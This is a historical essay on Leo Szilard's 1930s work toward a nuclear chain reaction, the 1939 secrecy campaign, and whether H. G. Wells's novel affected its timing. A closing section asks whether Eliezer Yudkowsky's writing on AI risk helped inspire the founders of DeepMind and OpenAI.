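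He saw at once that the fragments should release neutrons, because heavy nuclei need more neutrons for each proton than lighter ones do. A uranium-235 nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron contains 92 protons and 144 neutrons. It can split into barium, which has 56 protons, and krypton, which has 36. The heaviest stable forms of those elements contain 82 and 50 neutrons, so twelve are left over. Some of these might fly out and split other nuclei, or they might stay in the fragments and turn into protons by radioactive decay, as most in fact do. Only an experiment could show whether enough would escape to sustain a chain reaction.

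Szilard wanted to reach Enrico Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, and Joliot in Paris. He thought they were the most likely to have the same idea, and he wanted them to keep it from the Germans. But he got caught in heavy rain and spent a week or more in bed with a cold. By the time he recovered, Fermi had discussed a possible chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington.

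Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi he should keep the matter secret. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Rabi and Szilard went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was only a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds with pneumonia.

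Nobody in the room disputed the ten per cent estimate, but they disagreed about how to respond to it. Szilard said that both he and Fermi wanted to be conservative. Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's habit suits ordinary research, where a scientist who makes an exciting claim that turns out wrong loses some reputation. Szilard was weighing that loss against the harm a German bomb could do.

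### The experiment of 3 March

Szilard needed money again, to rent a gram of radium. His wealthy friends wanted to know how sure he was that the experiment would work. A less wealthy inventor he knew asked how much he needed and wrote a cheque for $2,000, a fifth of what Szilard had once asked Weizmann for. Lindemann's laboratory sent over a block of beryllium that Szilard had ordered in Europe for experiments of this kind. Columbia let him work there for three months, and Walter Zinn, a physicist at the university, had already built a suitable detector.

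They put the radium inside the beryllium, as Szilard and Chalmers had done, and exposed uranium to the slow neutrons that came out. Zinn's detector was an ionisation chamber, a gas-filled vessel that gives an electrical signal when a charged particle passes through it. Neutrons have no charge, so the chamber detects the nuclei they knock forward. Fast neutrons knock nuclei much harder than slow neutrons do, which produces larger signals. Large signals would therefore mean that the uranium was emitting fast neutrons of its own.

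Szilard and Zinn saw the neutrons from uranium fission in a single afternoon, on 3 March 1939. Fermi had been trying a different experiment, with a source that emitted fast neutrons, and it had not worked well. He borrowed Szilard's source and found the fission neutrons too.

The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5. By modern figures, only about 55 of every 100 slow neutrons that natural uranium absorbs cause a fission. At two neutrons per fission, 100 absorbed neutrons would produce 110 new ones, so the reaction would die out if more than ten of these escaped through the surface or were absorbed by other materials. At the true figure, they produce about 135. The Columbia estimate therefore made a chain reaction look barely possible, and Szilard's case for secrecy depended on other people not making a better measurement.

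### The attempt to stop publication

Szilard had written to Joliot on 2 February. According to Weart, he had heard of a telegram telling a visiting physicist that Joliot's experiments were secret, and he guessed that they concerned fission. He wrote that if uranium released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be extremely dangerous, particularly in the hands of certain governments. He suggested that physicists should perhaps prevent publication, but said that they had not yet decided anything and that he would cable if they did.

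Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski didn't reply. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he thought every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not mention secrecy. When weeks went by without a cable, the French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the plan, and they published.

| 1939 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | Szilard writes to Joliot |
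| 3 March | Szilard and Zinn detect neutrons from fission |
| 15 March | German troops invade what is left of Czechoslovakia |
| 16 March | The Columbia physicists send their papers to the *Physical Review* |
| Mid-March | *Nature* publishes the French discovery of the neutrons |
| 23 March | Cockcroft cables Columbia that he too has evidence of them |
| 31 March | Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist in America, asks Halban to delay further papers |
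| 7 April | Joliot cables his refusal and sends *Nature* an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission |
| 15 April | The *Physical Review* publishes the Columbia papers |
| 22 April | *Nature* publishes the French estimate |

At a meeting in Washington, Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy and Fermi for publication, but Fermi agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. Then they heard about the French note, and Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard answered that the number of neutrons was still unpublished, and that Joliot would have to agree to secrecy if the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department.

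While Pegram thought about it, Szilard's friends recruited most of the physicists they needed. Blackett and Cockcroft promised their support, Merle Tuve's group in Washington agreed to withhold papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted that the plan could work but drafted a letter asking his institute to wait. Journals would register each paper when it arrived and print it later, to protect young scientists' claims to their discoveries. Weisskopf remembered that they thought the plan hopeless but felt they had to try.

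The French had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and thought nuclear power would come long before a bomb. His team also needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power. As far as they knew, the request came from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia, and no leading American had signed it. They doubted that copies circulating in four countries would stay out of Germany. They also believed the secret was already out, because an American news agency had wrongly reported that physicists in Washington had found the same neutrons in February. Those physicists had seen a different, harmless kind, which the fragments give off some seconds later. Szilard explained this by cable, but Joliot still published.

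Pegram then released the Columbia papers, partly because of another misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew the results, and concluded that the news had spread. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a promise of secrecy.

Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded and that its failure was disastrous. The French estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, G. P. Thomson decided to warn the government, and in Germany physicists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. The estimate may also have prompted Soviet scientists to write to their academy.

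The harm is easier to accept than the claim that the plan came within an inch of success. Even if Joliot had agreed, the plan would still have had to prevent German physicists from repeating an experiment that Szilard and Zinn had done in an afternoon. Weart says that few laboratories had the radioactive source and the skill. But Cockcroft's cable of 23 March, sent about a week after the French note, shows how quickly others could reach the same result. He simply compared a solution containing uranium with one that had none, and found more slow neutrons in the first. The plan could have delayed German physicists by some months, which might have been valuable in 1939, but probably not by much more.

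Szilard returned to research. That spring he, Fermi and a graduate student named Herbert Anderson put uranium in water, which slows neutrons, and found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed. They were inclined to think this mixture would sustain a chain reaction. George Placzek, a physicist at Cornell, pointed out that water absorbs too many neutrons, and that with less water the uranium would absorb too many without splitting. Szilard switched to graphite, and by July his calculations looked promising. The *Physical Review* published the water experiment on 1 August, with Szilard as a co-author. The next day Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had drafted.

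### Did his efforts reduce the danger?

Grace interviewed Wellerstein for a study of whether Szilard had really foreseen a dangerous technology and done something useful about it. The study was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Grace's conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them.

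Grace credits Szilard with several correct predictions, including the possibility of a chain reaction and of a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. She is unsure whether he meant the patent to hide the idea or to get the military's attention, and says it did neither. The patent did stay unpublished until 1949, but Wellerstein remarks on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that this was a long time to hide something with no practical use. Wellerstein told Grace that the patent's main benefit was to keep Szilard interested in the subject.

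Grace and Wellerstein both rate the secrecy campaign higher. It failed in 1939, but it got physicists used to the idea of withholding papers, and many did so in 1940. Szilard withheld a long paper on reactors, and that spring Pegram persuaded Fermi to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Weart thinks withholding the carbon result mattered most. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, gave it up, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. By the summer of 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit was running a voluntary committee that vetted American fission papers before publication, without any government order.

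Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German programme "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways things could have gone. His efforts may have made little difference in practice, because the programme fell far behind for other reasons.

Szilard also worked to speed up the American project. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on Szilard and the later American missile build-up, argues that the race with Germany was a mistake. The Nazis decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, so the main effect of the American one was to hasten a dangerous weapon. Szilard couldn't have known that in 1939, and by his reasoning with Fermi he would have been right to act on a small chance of a German bomb. But the essay points out that he could not prepare for a German bomb without helping to bring an American one closer.

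## Would the chain reaction have come as soon without the novel?

Without Wells's *The World Set Free*, the chain reaction would have come later only if Szilard had missed his 1933 idea and the physicists of 1939 had needed the five years of thought he brought to fission. Szilard's state of mind in 1933 is hard to reconstruct, but the physicists of 1939 left dated notebooks, letters and papers, so we can count the weeks between these records.

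### Szilard without Wells

Without the novel, Szilard would still have known about neutrons and chemical chains, read Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power, and disliked hearing experts say that something could not be done. He could also have come across the idea of atomic destruction elsewhere. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, list other novels on the subject, including Anatole France's *Penguin Island* (1908) and Harold Nicolson's *Public Faces*, which came out in 1932, the year Szilard read Wells.

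Scientists had been giving similar warnings for thirty years. In 1903 Soddy called the Earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that people would certainly gain control of atomic energy, and that scientists must hold themselves responsible for the results. Two years later the British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane said that only divine intervention could save humanity from weapons that used the forces inside the atom. Szilard named Wells as his source and didn't name any of these scientists, so we can't assume their warnings would have impressed him as much.

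Rutherford's own experiments also suggested a chain reaction. According to Badash and colleagues, the "moonshine" remark bothered Szilard so much that he went to the Cavendish and proposed a chain without neutrons. Alpha particles would knock protons out of light elements, and the protons would split lithium into more alpha particles. Rutherford threw him out, and the arithmetic is on Rutherford's side. About one alpha particle in 50,000 transmuted nitrogen, about one proton in a hundred million split lithium, and each split gave two alpha particles. The multiplication factor *k* is therefore

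2 × (1/50,000) × (1/100,000,000) = 4 × 10⁻¹³

It has to be at least 1. Badash and colleagues put this visit before the street crossing, but in his own accounts Szilard goes straight from the newspaper to neutrons. Either way, he was trying to prove Rutherford wrong.

The novel may even have delayed the chain reaction. Szilard said that he kept his patent secret because he had read Wells. If he hadn't read Wells, he might have published the idea in 1934, when laboratories in Rome, and later in Berlin and Paris, were bombarding uranium with neutrons and mistaking the products for new elements. Somebody might then have looked for extra neutrons and found fission early. An early discovery is unlikely, though, because the physicists who heard the idea from Szilard himself did nothing about it, and his specification would have directed readers to beryllium and double neutrons.

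### Other claims to the idea before fission

Weart writes that for more than five years Szilard, "and he alone", had concentrated on the problem. That is fair if "concentrated" means working on it, but at least four other physicists have some claim to have thought of a nuclear chain reaction before 1939.

| Physicist | Date of the idea | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz Houtermans, Berlin | 1932 | later reports |
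| John Dunning, Columbia | some time in 1932–35 | his notebook for January 1939 |
| Leo Szilard, London | autumn 1933 | his patent application of March 1934 |
| Lev Landau, Soviet Union | 1934 | a recollection by Rudolf Peierls, printed in 1979 |
| Frédéric Joliot, Paris | December 1935 | the text of his Nobel lecture |

The Houtermans claim is the weakest, and it remains a rumour until somebody produces a document from 1932. He was certainly capable of the idea. In 1929 he and the British astronomer Robert Atkinson had suggested that stars shine because light nuclei take up protons. In one version the process ends in beryllium-8, which breaks into two helium nuclei, so the reaction renews its own helium. But this reaction needs the heat of a star and doesn't involve neutrons. Khriplovich (1992), in *The Eventful Life of Fritz Houtermans*, cites an unpublished report of August 1941 in which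 Houtermans discussed how to set off nuclear chain reactions, but cites nothing by him on the subject from 1932.

Dunning's evidence is better. On 26 January 1939, the day after his group at Columbia detected fission, he wrote in his laboratory notebook that secondary neutrons would make a self-perpetuating reaction possible. He added that he had considered this "since 1932-35" as a main hope of releasing atomic energy. He was writing several years later, and the range of dates suggests he wasn't sure when he had begun.

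Landau's remark is the closest to Szilard's idea. When someone asked him in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he answered that it seemed to be with charged particles, but that if anyone ever found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Peierls, a German-born physicist who later worked on the British bomb, repeated the remark more than forty years later and may have sharpened it.

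Apart from Szilard's, Joliot's claim is the only one supported by a text from the time. He and Irène Curie shared the Nobel lecture of 12 December 1935, which the Curie museum has published in French as Joliot-Curie's *Conférence Nobel* (1935). At the end of his part, Joliot predicted that researchers who could build and break elements at will would learn to produce explosive transmutations, "véritables réactions chimiques à chaînes" (true chemical chain reactions). If these spread through matter, they would release an enormous amount of usable energy. If they spread to every element on the planet, they would cause a cataclysm, and he wondered whether this was why some stars suddenly brighten. He hoped that researchers would take the necessary precautions.

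Joliot doesn't explain in the lecture what would carry the reaction from one atom to the next. He mentions neutrons several times as projectiles, but not in this passage. He describes the goal and the danger and uses the word "chain", but he lacks the mechanism that Szilard had already put in a patent application. The fear of a burning planet was also older than Wells's novel, since Rutherford had joked in 1903 about a detonator that would turn the globe into helium.

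Rutherford himself came close to the idea of a chain reaction in January 1936. He said in a lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if somebody could produce them in quantity with little energy, as a chain reaction does. That same month, Bohr thought that atomic power became more remote the more physicists learned about nuclei.

Several people had therefore reached the idea, or nearly reached it, within four years of Chadwick's discovery of the neutron. They could not use it because nobody knew of a suitable element. Hahn and Strassmann found one in December 1938 while working out the chemistry of Fermi's uranium experiments, and Szilard had no part in that work.

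### The race of 1939, counted in weeks

Hahn and Strassmann published on 6 January 1939. The table counts from that date.

| Date | Weeks | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January | 3 | Szilard tells the banker Lewis Strauss that fission might lead to atomic bombs |
| 26 January | 3 | Dunning writes about a self-perpetuating neutron reaction |
| 26 January | 3 | Bohr and Fermi announce fission at a conference in Washington |
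| 11 February | 5 | *Science News Letter* mentions fission and explosives together in print |
| 3 March | 8 | Szilard and Zinn detect neutrons from fission |
| 18 March | 10 | *Nature* prints the Paris group's discovery of the same neutrons |
| 22 April | 15 | *Nature* prints the Paris estimate of about 3.5 neutrons per fission |
| 24 April | 15 | Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, in Hamburg, write to the German War Office about an explosive |
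| 26 April | 16 | A British minister asks for help in obtaining Belgium's uranium |
| 29 April | 16 | Officials and physicists meet in Berlin and decide to secure Germany's uranium |
| June | 21–25 | Siegfried Flügge, in Berlin, publishes a calculation of a uranium explosion |

The written record puts Szilard one day ahead of Dunning in seeing what fission might mean. He probably understood it some days before he told Strauss, but Fermi was also discussing a possible chain reaction in Washington at the end of January.

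Physicists elsewhere took up fission with little prompting. Luis Alvarez, at Berkeley, read about it in a newspaper at the barber's and left before his haircut was finished. His colleague Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, at first thought he had proved fission impossible. Alvarez showed him the signals on an oscilloscope, and within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that neutrons should come out too. In February Oppenheimer wrote to a friend that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride might blow itself up. That amount of natural uranium would not explode, but he had seen that a bomb might be possible without hearing it from Szilard.

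Some good physicists did miss the possibility of a chain reaction. Otto Frisch, who with his aunt Lise Meitner had explained fission, did not think of it until his Copenhagen colleague Christian Møller suggested it. Frisch objected that a chain reaction would already have happened in uranium ore, but ore contains other elements that absorb neutrons, and natural uranium cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Einstein hadn't thought of it either when Szilard told him about it in the summer of 1939.

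The Paris group gives the best evidence of what would have happened without Szilard. Joliot had already predicted nuclear chains in public, and his experiments were under way before Szilard's letter of 2 February could have reached him. *Nature* published the group's result fifteen days after Szilard and Zinn got theirs, so the gap between the measurements was even shorter. In May, Adler and von Halban's note *Nuclear Physics* (1939), also in *Nature*, discussed how to control a chain reaction and warned that a system rich in uranium might explode.

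The Paris estimate of 22 April also prompted the German, British and Soviet responses, none of which needed anything from Columbia. In Göttingen, Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on a "uranium burner". Flügge calculated that a large enough mass of uranium would be used up in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. In the Soviet Union, Igor Tamm reportedly told students that a bomb could now destroy a city out to a radius of perhaps ten kilometres.

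The theory of reactors followed the same pattern. *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors*, a later paper by Weart, examines the four-factor formula, which gives *k* for a reactor so large that no neutrons escape:

k = η × ε × p × f

η is the number of neutrons released for each slow neutron that uranium absorbs, and ε accounts for the few extra neutrons from fissions that fast neutrons cause. *p* is the probability that a neutron slows down without being captured, and *f* is the share of slow neutrons absorbed by the uranium rather than by other materials. Typical values for lumps of uranium metal in graphite give 1.33 × 1.03 × 0.89 × 0.88, or about 1.07, so the chain reaction can sustain itself only if at most about seven per cent of the neutrons escape.

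Physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered this formula independently at least six times, while wartime secrecy kept them apart. Most of them ignored it, and it was combined with experiments in only two cases. From 1939 on, the ideas were much more common than the patience to build a reactor.

### What the five-year start changed

Szilard's early work gave him a neutron source, a plan for the experiment, and a reason to want secrecy before there was anything to hide. The source had the most direct effect, since his experiment with Zinn and Fermi's experiment both came to depend on it. Without it, the Columbia experiments would have taken longer, but the Paris result would still have arrived within about two weeks.

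Nobody learned from Szilard's sealed patent. He had worked out the critical size of a chain-reacting sphere in 1934, but in June 1939 Peierls wrote his own paper on critical mass in Birmingham. Peierls hesitated to publish because he didn't want to draw attention to the subject, but went ahead once he was convinced that a chain reaction in ordinary uranium was very unlikely and that nobody would be able to separate enough uranium-235.

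Others wanted secrecy too. On 27 January 1939, before Szilard had approached Fermi, Dunning recorded that his group had agreed to keep its results "rigorously quiet" because of the international implications. Szilard turned this wish for secrecy into a campaign across several countries. If that campaign slowed the Germans, his early start did more to delay a rival bomb than to hasten the chain reaction.

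Szilard's persistence may have mattered more than anything he invented. In the summer of 1939 Fermi went to Michigan to study cosmic rays, while Szilard stayed in New York, wrote to graphite manufacturers and planned a large experiment with uranium and carbon. He had already raised private money to rent 2.35 grams of radium, buy 500 pounds of uranium oxide and free Zinn from teaching. At the California Institute of Technology, several nuclear physicists knew about fission, but nobody pursued it. Szilard was persistent by temperament, but five years of thinking about chain reactions must have helped.

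Szilard also contributed through Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, which led to a government committee and, early in 1940, to $6,000 from the military. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Early Atomic Science* (2014) describes that committee as poorly funded and stalled. Pressure from Britain revived the American effort. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, and a British committee endorsed the project in 1941. That August the Australian physicist Mark Oliphant crossed the Atlantic to ask why the Americans were doing so little. Szilard was not involved in any of this British work, and it would probably have happened without him.

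### Churchill and the other readers

The novel could also have affected the timing through other people. Graham Farmelo, who wrote a history of Winston Churchill's dealings with nuclear weapons, makes the strongest case for this. He argues in HuffPost that the book introduced millions of readers to nuclear war, including Churchill, the first leader to approve developing the bomb. He thinks Churchill was better prepared for the bomb than any other national leader.

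Churchill's essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" asked whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might have the force of a thousand tons of cordite and destroy a township. The BBC and the New York Review of Books date the essay to 1924, while the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb* dates it to 1927 and says that it alludes to the weapon in Wells's novel. In "Fifty Years Hence" (1931), Churchill wrote that scientists were looking for the match that would light the nuclear bonfire, which was Soddy's earlier problem of how to trigger the release of atomic energy. Times Higher Education's review of Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* traces Churchill's fascination with the subject to his reading of Wells.

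But the New York Review of Books points out that Churchill consulted the physicist Frederick Lindemann, not Wells, before writing the earlier essay. The details fit a scientific source. Wells's bomb is two feet across and burns for weeks, while Churchill's fits in a hand and goes off at once. In a 1915 lecture Soddy had estimated that a pound of matter might release as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite. An orange-sized lump weighs about five and a half pounds if it is lead and about nine if it is uranium, so by Soddy's estimate it would equal 800 to 1,400 tons. Churchill's thousand tons falls within that range. This may be a coincidence, but the figure can be explained without Wells. Churchill could easily have got his interest from the novel and his numbers from Lindemann.

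It is much harder to find anything that Churchill did sooner because of Wells. Before the war began in September 1939, Lindemann persuaded him to write to the air minister that an atomic bomb could not be made in time to matter. Gulf News' *The hidden history of Churchill's bomb* says he showed none of his usual imagination when he approved the project. According to the International Churchill Society's review (2015), Farmelo argues that Churchill wasted months before answering Roosevelt's offer of a joint project and grasped the bomb's importance only in August 1943. The reviewer finds this odd, given what Churchill had written in 1924. If the novel affected British policy through him, it did not speed it up.

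At least two physicists besides Szilard knew the book. Soddy seems to have liked the novel, but he had been issuing his own warnings for a decade. Rutherford mentioned it in lectures in Washington in April 1914, months after it came out, and said that controlling the rate of decay did not "at present seem at all promising". He spent the next two decades discouraging such hopes in public, though around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country.

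Eugene Wigner recalled that he, Szilard and Teller had hoped atomic weapons would force nations to put their armies under a common authority, and that this hope drove them almost as much as their fear of a German bomb. This is very close to Wells's thesis in *The World Set Free*. Szilard may have passed it on to the other two, but refugees from Europe in 1939 had their own reasons to want an end to war between states.

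### An estimate

We can only roughly estimate how much the novel could have affected the timing. Szilard repeatedly denied that it set him thinking, and he had other routes to the idea of a chain reaction. A chance of between one in twenty and one in four that he would have missed the idea without Wells seems generous.

If Szilard had missed it, physicists would have lost perhaps two weeks in March 1939. At worst, if nobody else had pushed the graphite work or gone to Einstein that summer, they might have lost six months on the way to the first working reactor, which Fermi's team started in December 1942. Multiplying the low figures together gives an average gain of less than a day, and multiplying the high ones gives about six and a half weeks.

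Secrecy would have delayed the chain reaction. If there was one chance in fifty that a Szilard who hadn't read Wells would have published in 1934 and led somebody to fission two years early, the novel delayed the chain reaction by about two weeks on average. The estimated average effect therefore ranges from a delay of about two weeks to a gain of about six, and the most likely single outcome is that the novel made no difference to the date.

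## Did writing about the dangers of AI recruit the founders of AI laboratories?

Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, gave a writer on the dangers of AI much more credit than Szilard gave Wells. On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote on Twitter, "eliezer has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else." AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. Altman was referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American who has argued for some twenty years that such a system could kill everyone.

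Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, reprinted the post, in which Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many of "us" interested in AGI, had helped the London laboratory DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. In a follow-up he suggested that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. Altman was needling a critic, and he was writing seven years after OpenAI began. But he co-founded the company, and his claims can be checked against older documents.

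### Yudkowsky before and after he changed his mind

In his first years as a writer, Yudkowsky urged humanity to create minds smarter than its own "as fast as possible", as he put it in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he wrote in 1996 at the age of seventeen. He argued that delay would mean more deaths, since some 150,000 people die every day, many of them from causes that a better mind might remove. He also assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is right and do it, so he saw little to fear. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build such a mind. The institute, since renamed MIRI, published Katja Grace's study of Szilard.

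Over the next few years Yudkowsky dropped the second assumption. In essays of 2008 he explained that a machine can be extremely clever and still pursue a goal worthless to people, because intelligence doesn't determine what it is used for. Without that assumption, the argument for haste becomes an argument against it, because a team that hurries will probably build in the wrong goal, and a superhuman machine would be hard to correct afterwards. He wrote that he had realized he could have destroyed the world himself. By June 2010, when the charity evaluator GiveWell discussed the institute in *Singularity Summit* (2010), its mission was to lower the risks of superhuman AI.

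Even then the institute hoped to design a provably safe AI and have it built before anyone built an unsafe one. Yudkowsky later gave up on that plan, and in March 2023 he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. His message to readers therefore depended on the year. In 1998 it was that superhuman AI was possible and urgent, in 2010 that it was possible, deadly and a job for the right people, and in 2023 that nobody should build it. Altman did not say which of these messages he had in mind, though he was eleven when the 1996 essay appeared.

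### DeepMind: an introduction to Peter Thiel

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, and Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and game designer from London, met as researchers at University College London in 2009. They founded DeepMind the next year with Hassabis's friend Mustafa Suleyman. Millicosm's *Book Review*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, describes how they found their first investor. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference in America, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a technology investor and one of the institute's main donors, who put money into DeepMind.

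Altman's claim about DeepMind is therefore right, but Yudkowsky helped through his acquaintance with Thiel, and it is harder to show that his arguments helped. According to *Book review*, a review on the forum LessWrong, Thiel invested partly because hardly anyone else would. By late 2012 he had stopped because he found AI too expensive and too mainstream, although fear of AI would have been a reason to keep investing.

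The inventor Ray Kurzweil, rather than Yudkowsky, persuaded Legg that AGI was coming. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in a 2023 interview published as *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he formed his views around 2001, when he read Kurzweil's mostly hopeful book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He took from it the idea that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that people would then have a growing incentive to find algorithms that could use them, and that in the 2020s it should become possible to train a system on more data than a person meets in a lifetime. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50 per cent and has not changed the figure. According to TIME, he returned to university in 2003 because of this forecast, to take a doctorate on machine superintelligence in Switzerland.

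Legg knew the warnings well before he founded a laboratory. He had worked for Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who advised the Singularity Institute but thought its fears unjustified. Goertzel made that case in 2010 in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* on his blog, The Multiverse According to Ben. Legg took the danger more seriously than Goertzel did. On Halloween 2009, he gave a talk in London to about fifty people. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes the last slide, a vision of the early 2020s that Legg called "the Halloween Scenario".

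In the same year, Shane Legg wrote down why he would not follow the institute's advice, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*. He understood the institute to believe that AGI was so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, working towards a provably correct design, could produce a safe one. He thought that relying on one such project meant "almost certain failure". He proposed an organisation that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and study safety in the background. When a team got close to AGI, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

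In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he gave a further reason for deciding to build AI even though he had read the warning and accepted most of it. Researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he expected any abstract analysis of its safety to be very shaky. He thought they would have to get closer to building one to learn how to make it safe. One objection is that researchers can study and check a class of designs without racing to complete one.

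In that interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered germ, and guessed there was a "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" chance that it would wipe people out within a year of reaching human level. Asked whether people were aware enough of the risk, he said no, but added that awareness could do harm as well as good, since large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

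Hassabis, by contrast, "was never part of the Singularity crowd", Mallaby writes. The book that mattered to him, according to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), was Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, which he read during his doctorate in neuroscience. The military trains Ender, a small, brilliant boy, on a space station to save humanity from an alien species. Hassabis felt that somebody had written a book about him. At the end Ender learns that his last training exercise was a real battle, in which he exterminated the aliens. A reader can find a warning there too, but in the anecdote Hassabis sees himself in the hero. He had also wanted to understand how the universe and the mind work since long before he met Legg. Mallaby had "unprecedented access" to him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine* (2026), so much of this is probably how Hassabis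 describes himself.

Hassabis got one idea from the Singularity Institute's circle, or at least shared it with them. He thought safe AI was most likely if a single project stayed ahead of everyone else, and he sometimes talked of gathering an elite group of scientists in a secluded place to finish the work. The LessWrong reviewer compares this to a Manhattan Project.

DeepMind also raised the dangers of AI when hiring. Legg told TIME that he used to talk to applicants about how soon AGI might come and what it might do, to see how they reacted, because many people found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, said that her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job. Finding people to work on safety was harder. Legg told Patel that DeepMind made its first safety hire in about 2013, and that the man would agree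 only to part-time safety work, for fear of damaging his career.

### OpenAI: from Bostrom's book to an email about Google

Yudkowsky's arguments reached a much larger audience through *Superintelligence* (2014) by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who drew on them heavily. In August 2014 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, a primer on the subject, he also called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million to study the danger.

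The book can't have been what first alarmed Musk. He was an early investor in DeepMind, and before the book came out he had tried to buy the laboratory, supposedly to keep it safe for humanity. Hassabis turned him down in favour of Google. Musk may have helped bring Google in, since he had boasted about his investment to Larry Page, one of Google's founders.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind |
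| August 2014 | Musk recommends *Superintelligence* |
| February 2015 | Altman publishes the first of two posts on machine intelligence |
| 25 May 2015 | Altman proposes a new AI laboratory to Musk by email |
| June 2015 | Altman sends Musk a plan, and Musk agrees to it |
| 2015 | Musk attends a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX |
| 11 December 2015 | Musk and Altman announce OpenAI |

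Altman was then president of Y Combinator, a firm that invests in new companies. His post *Machine intelligence, part 1* began by explaining why people should fear machine intelligence, which he called probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more likely to strike, but unlikely to kill everybody. He argued that a machine could harm people without hating them, because it might need resources they were using, much as people wash their hands without bearing bacteria any ill will. This is Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's argument, and Altman recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

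At the end of *Machine intelligence, part 2*, his post about remedies, Altman thanked the people who had read his drafts. They included Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute, and Dario Amodei, whom he thanked "especially" and who later co-founded Anthropic. So in early 2015 Altman was taking advice on the danger of AI from the head of the organisation that had done most to publicise it. This is the best evidence from the time for his 2023 claim, though it shows only that Yudkowsky's colleague helped with the posts, which Altman wrote before the laboratory was founded.

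Neither post announced a laboratory. Altman asked governments to regulate, and VentureBeat's *Why Y Combinator's Sam Altman thinks AI needs regulation* picked out his hope that rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". He also wanted governments to fund groups that obeyed the rules. Another of his posts from that February, which a LessWrong user linked as *YC President Sam Altman The Software Revolution*, contains the thought that people might build a good AI to stop a bad one. Altman warned there that the new threats would not be like the atomic bomb, since a small group could produce them without the resources of a state. (Wells had expected the same of atomic bombs.)

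In June 2015 Sam Altman told an audience at Airbnb that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, quotes the joke along with his more serious remarks that the American president should commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety and that Altman had just invested in a company doing safety research.

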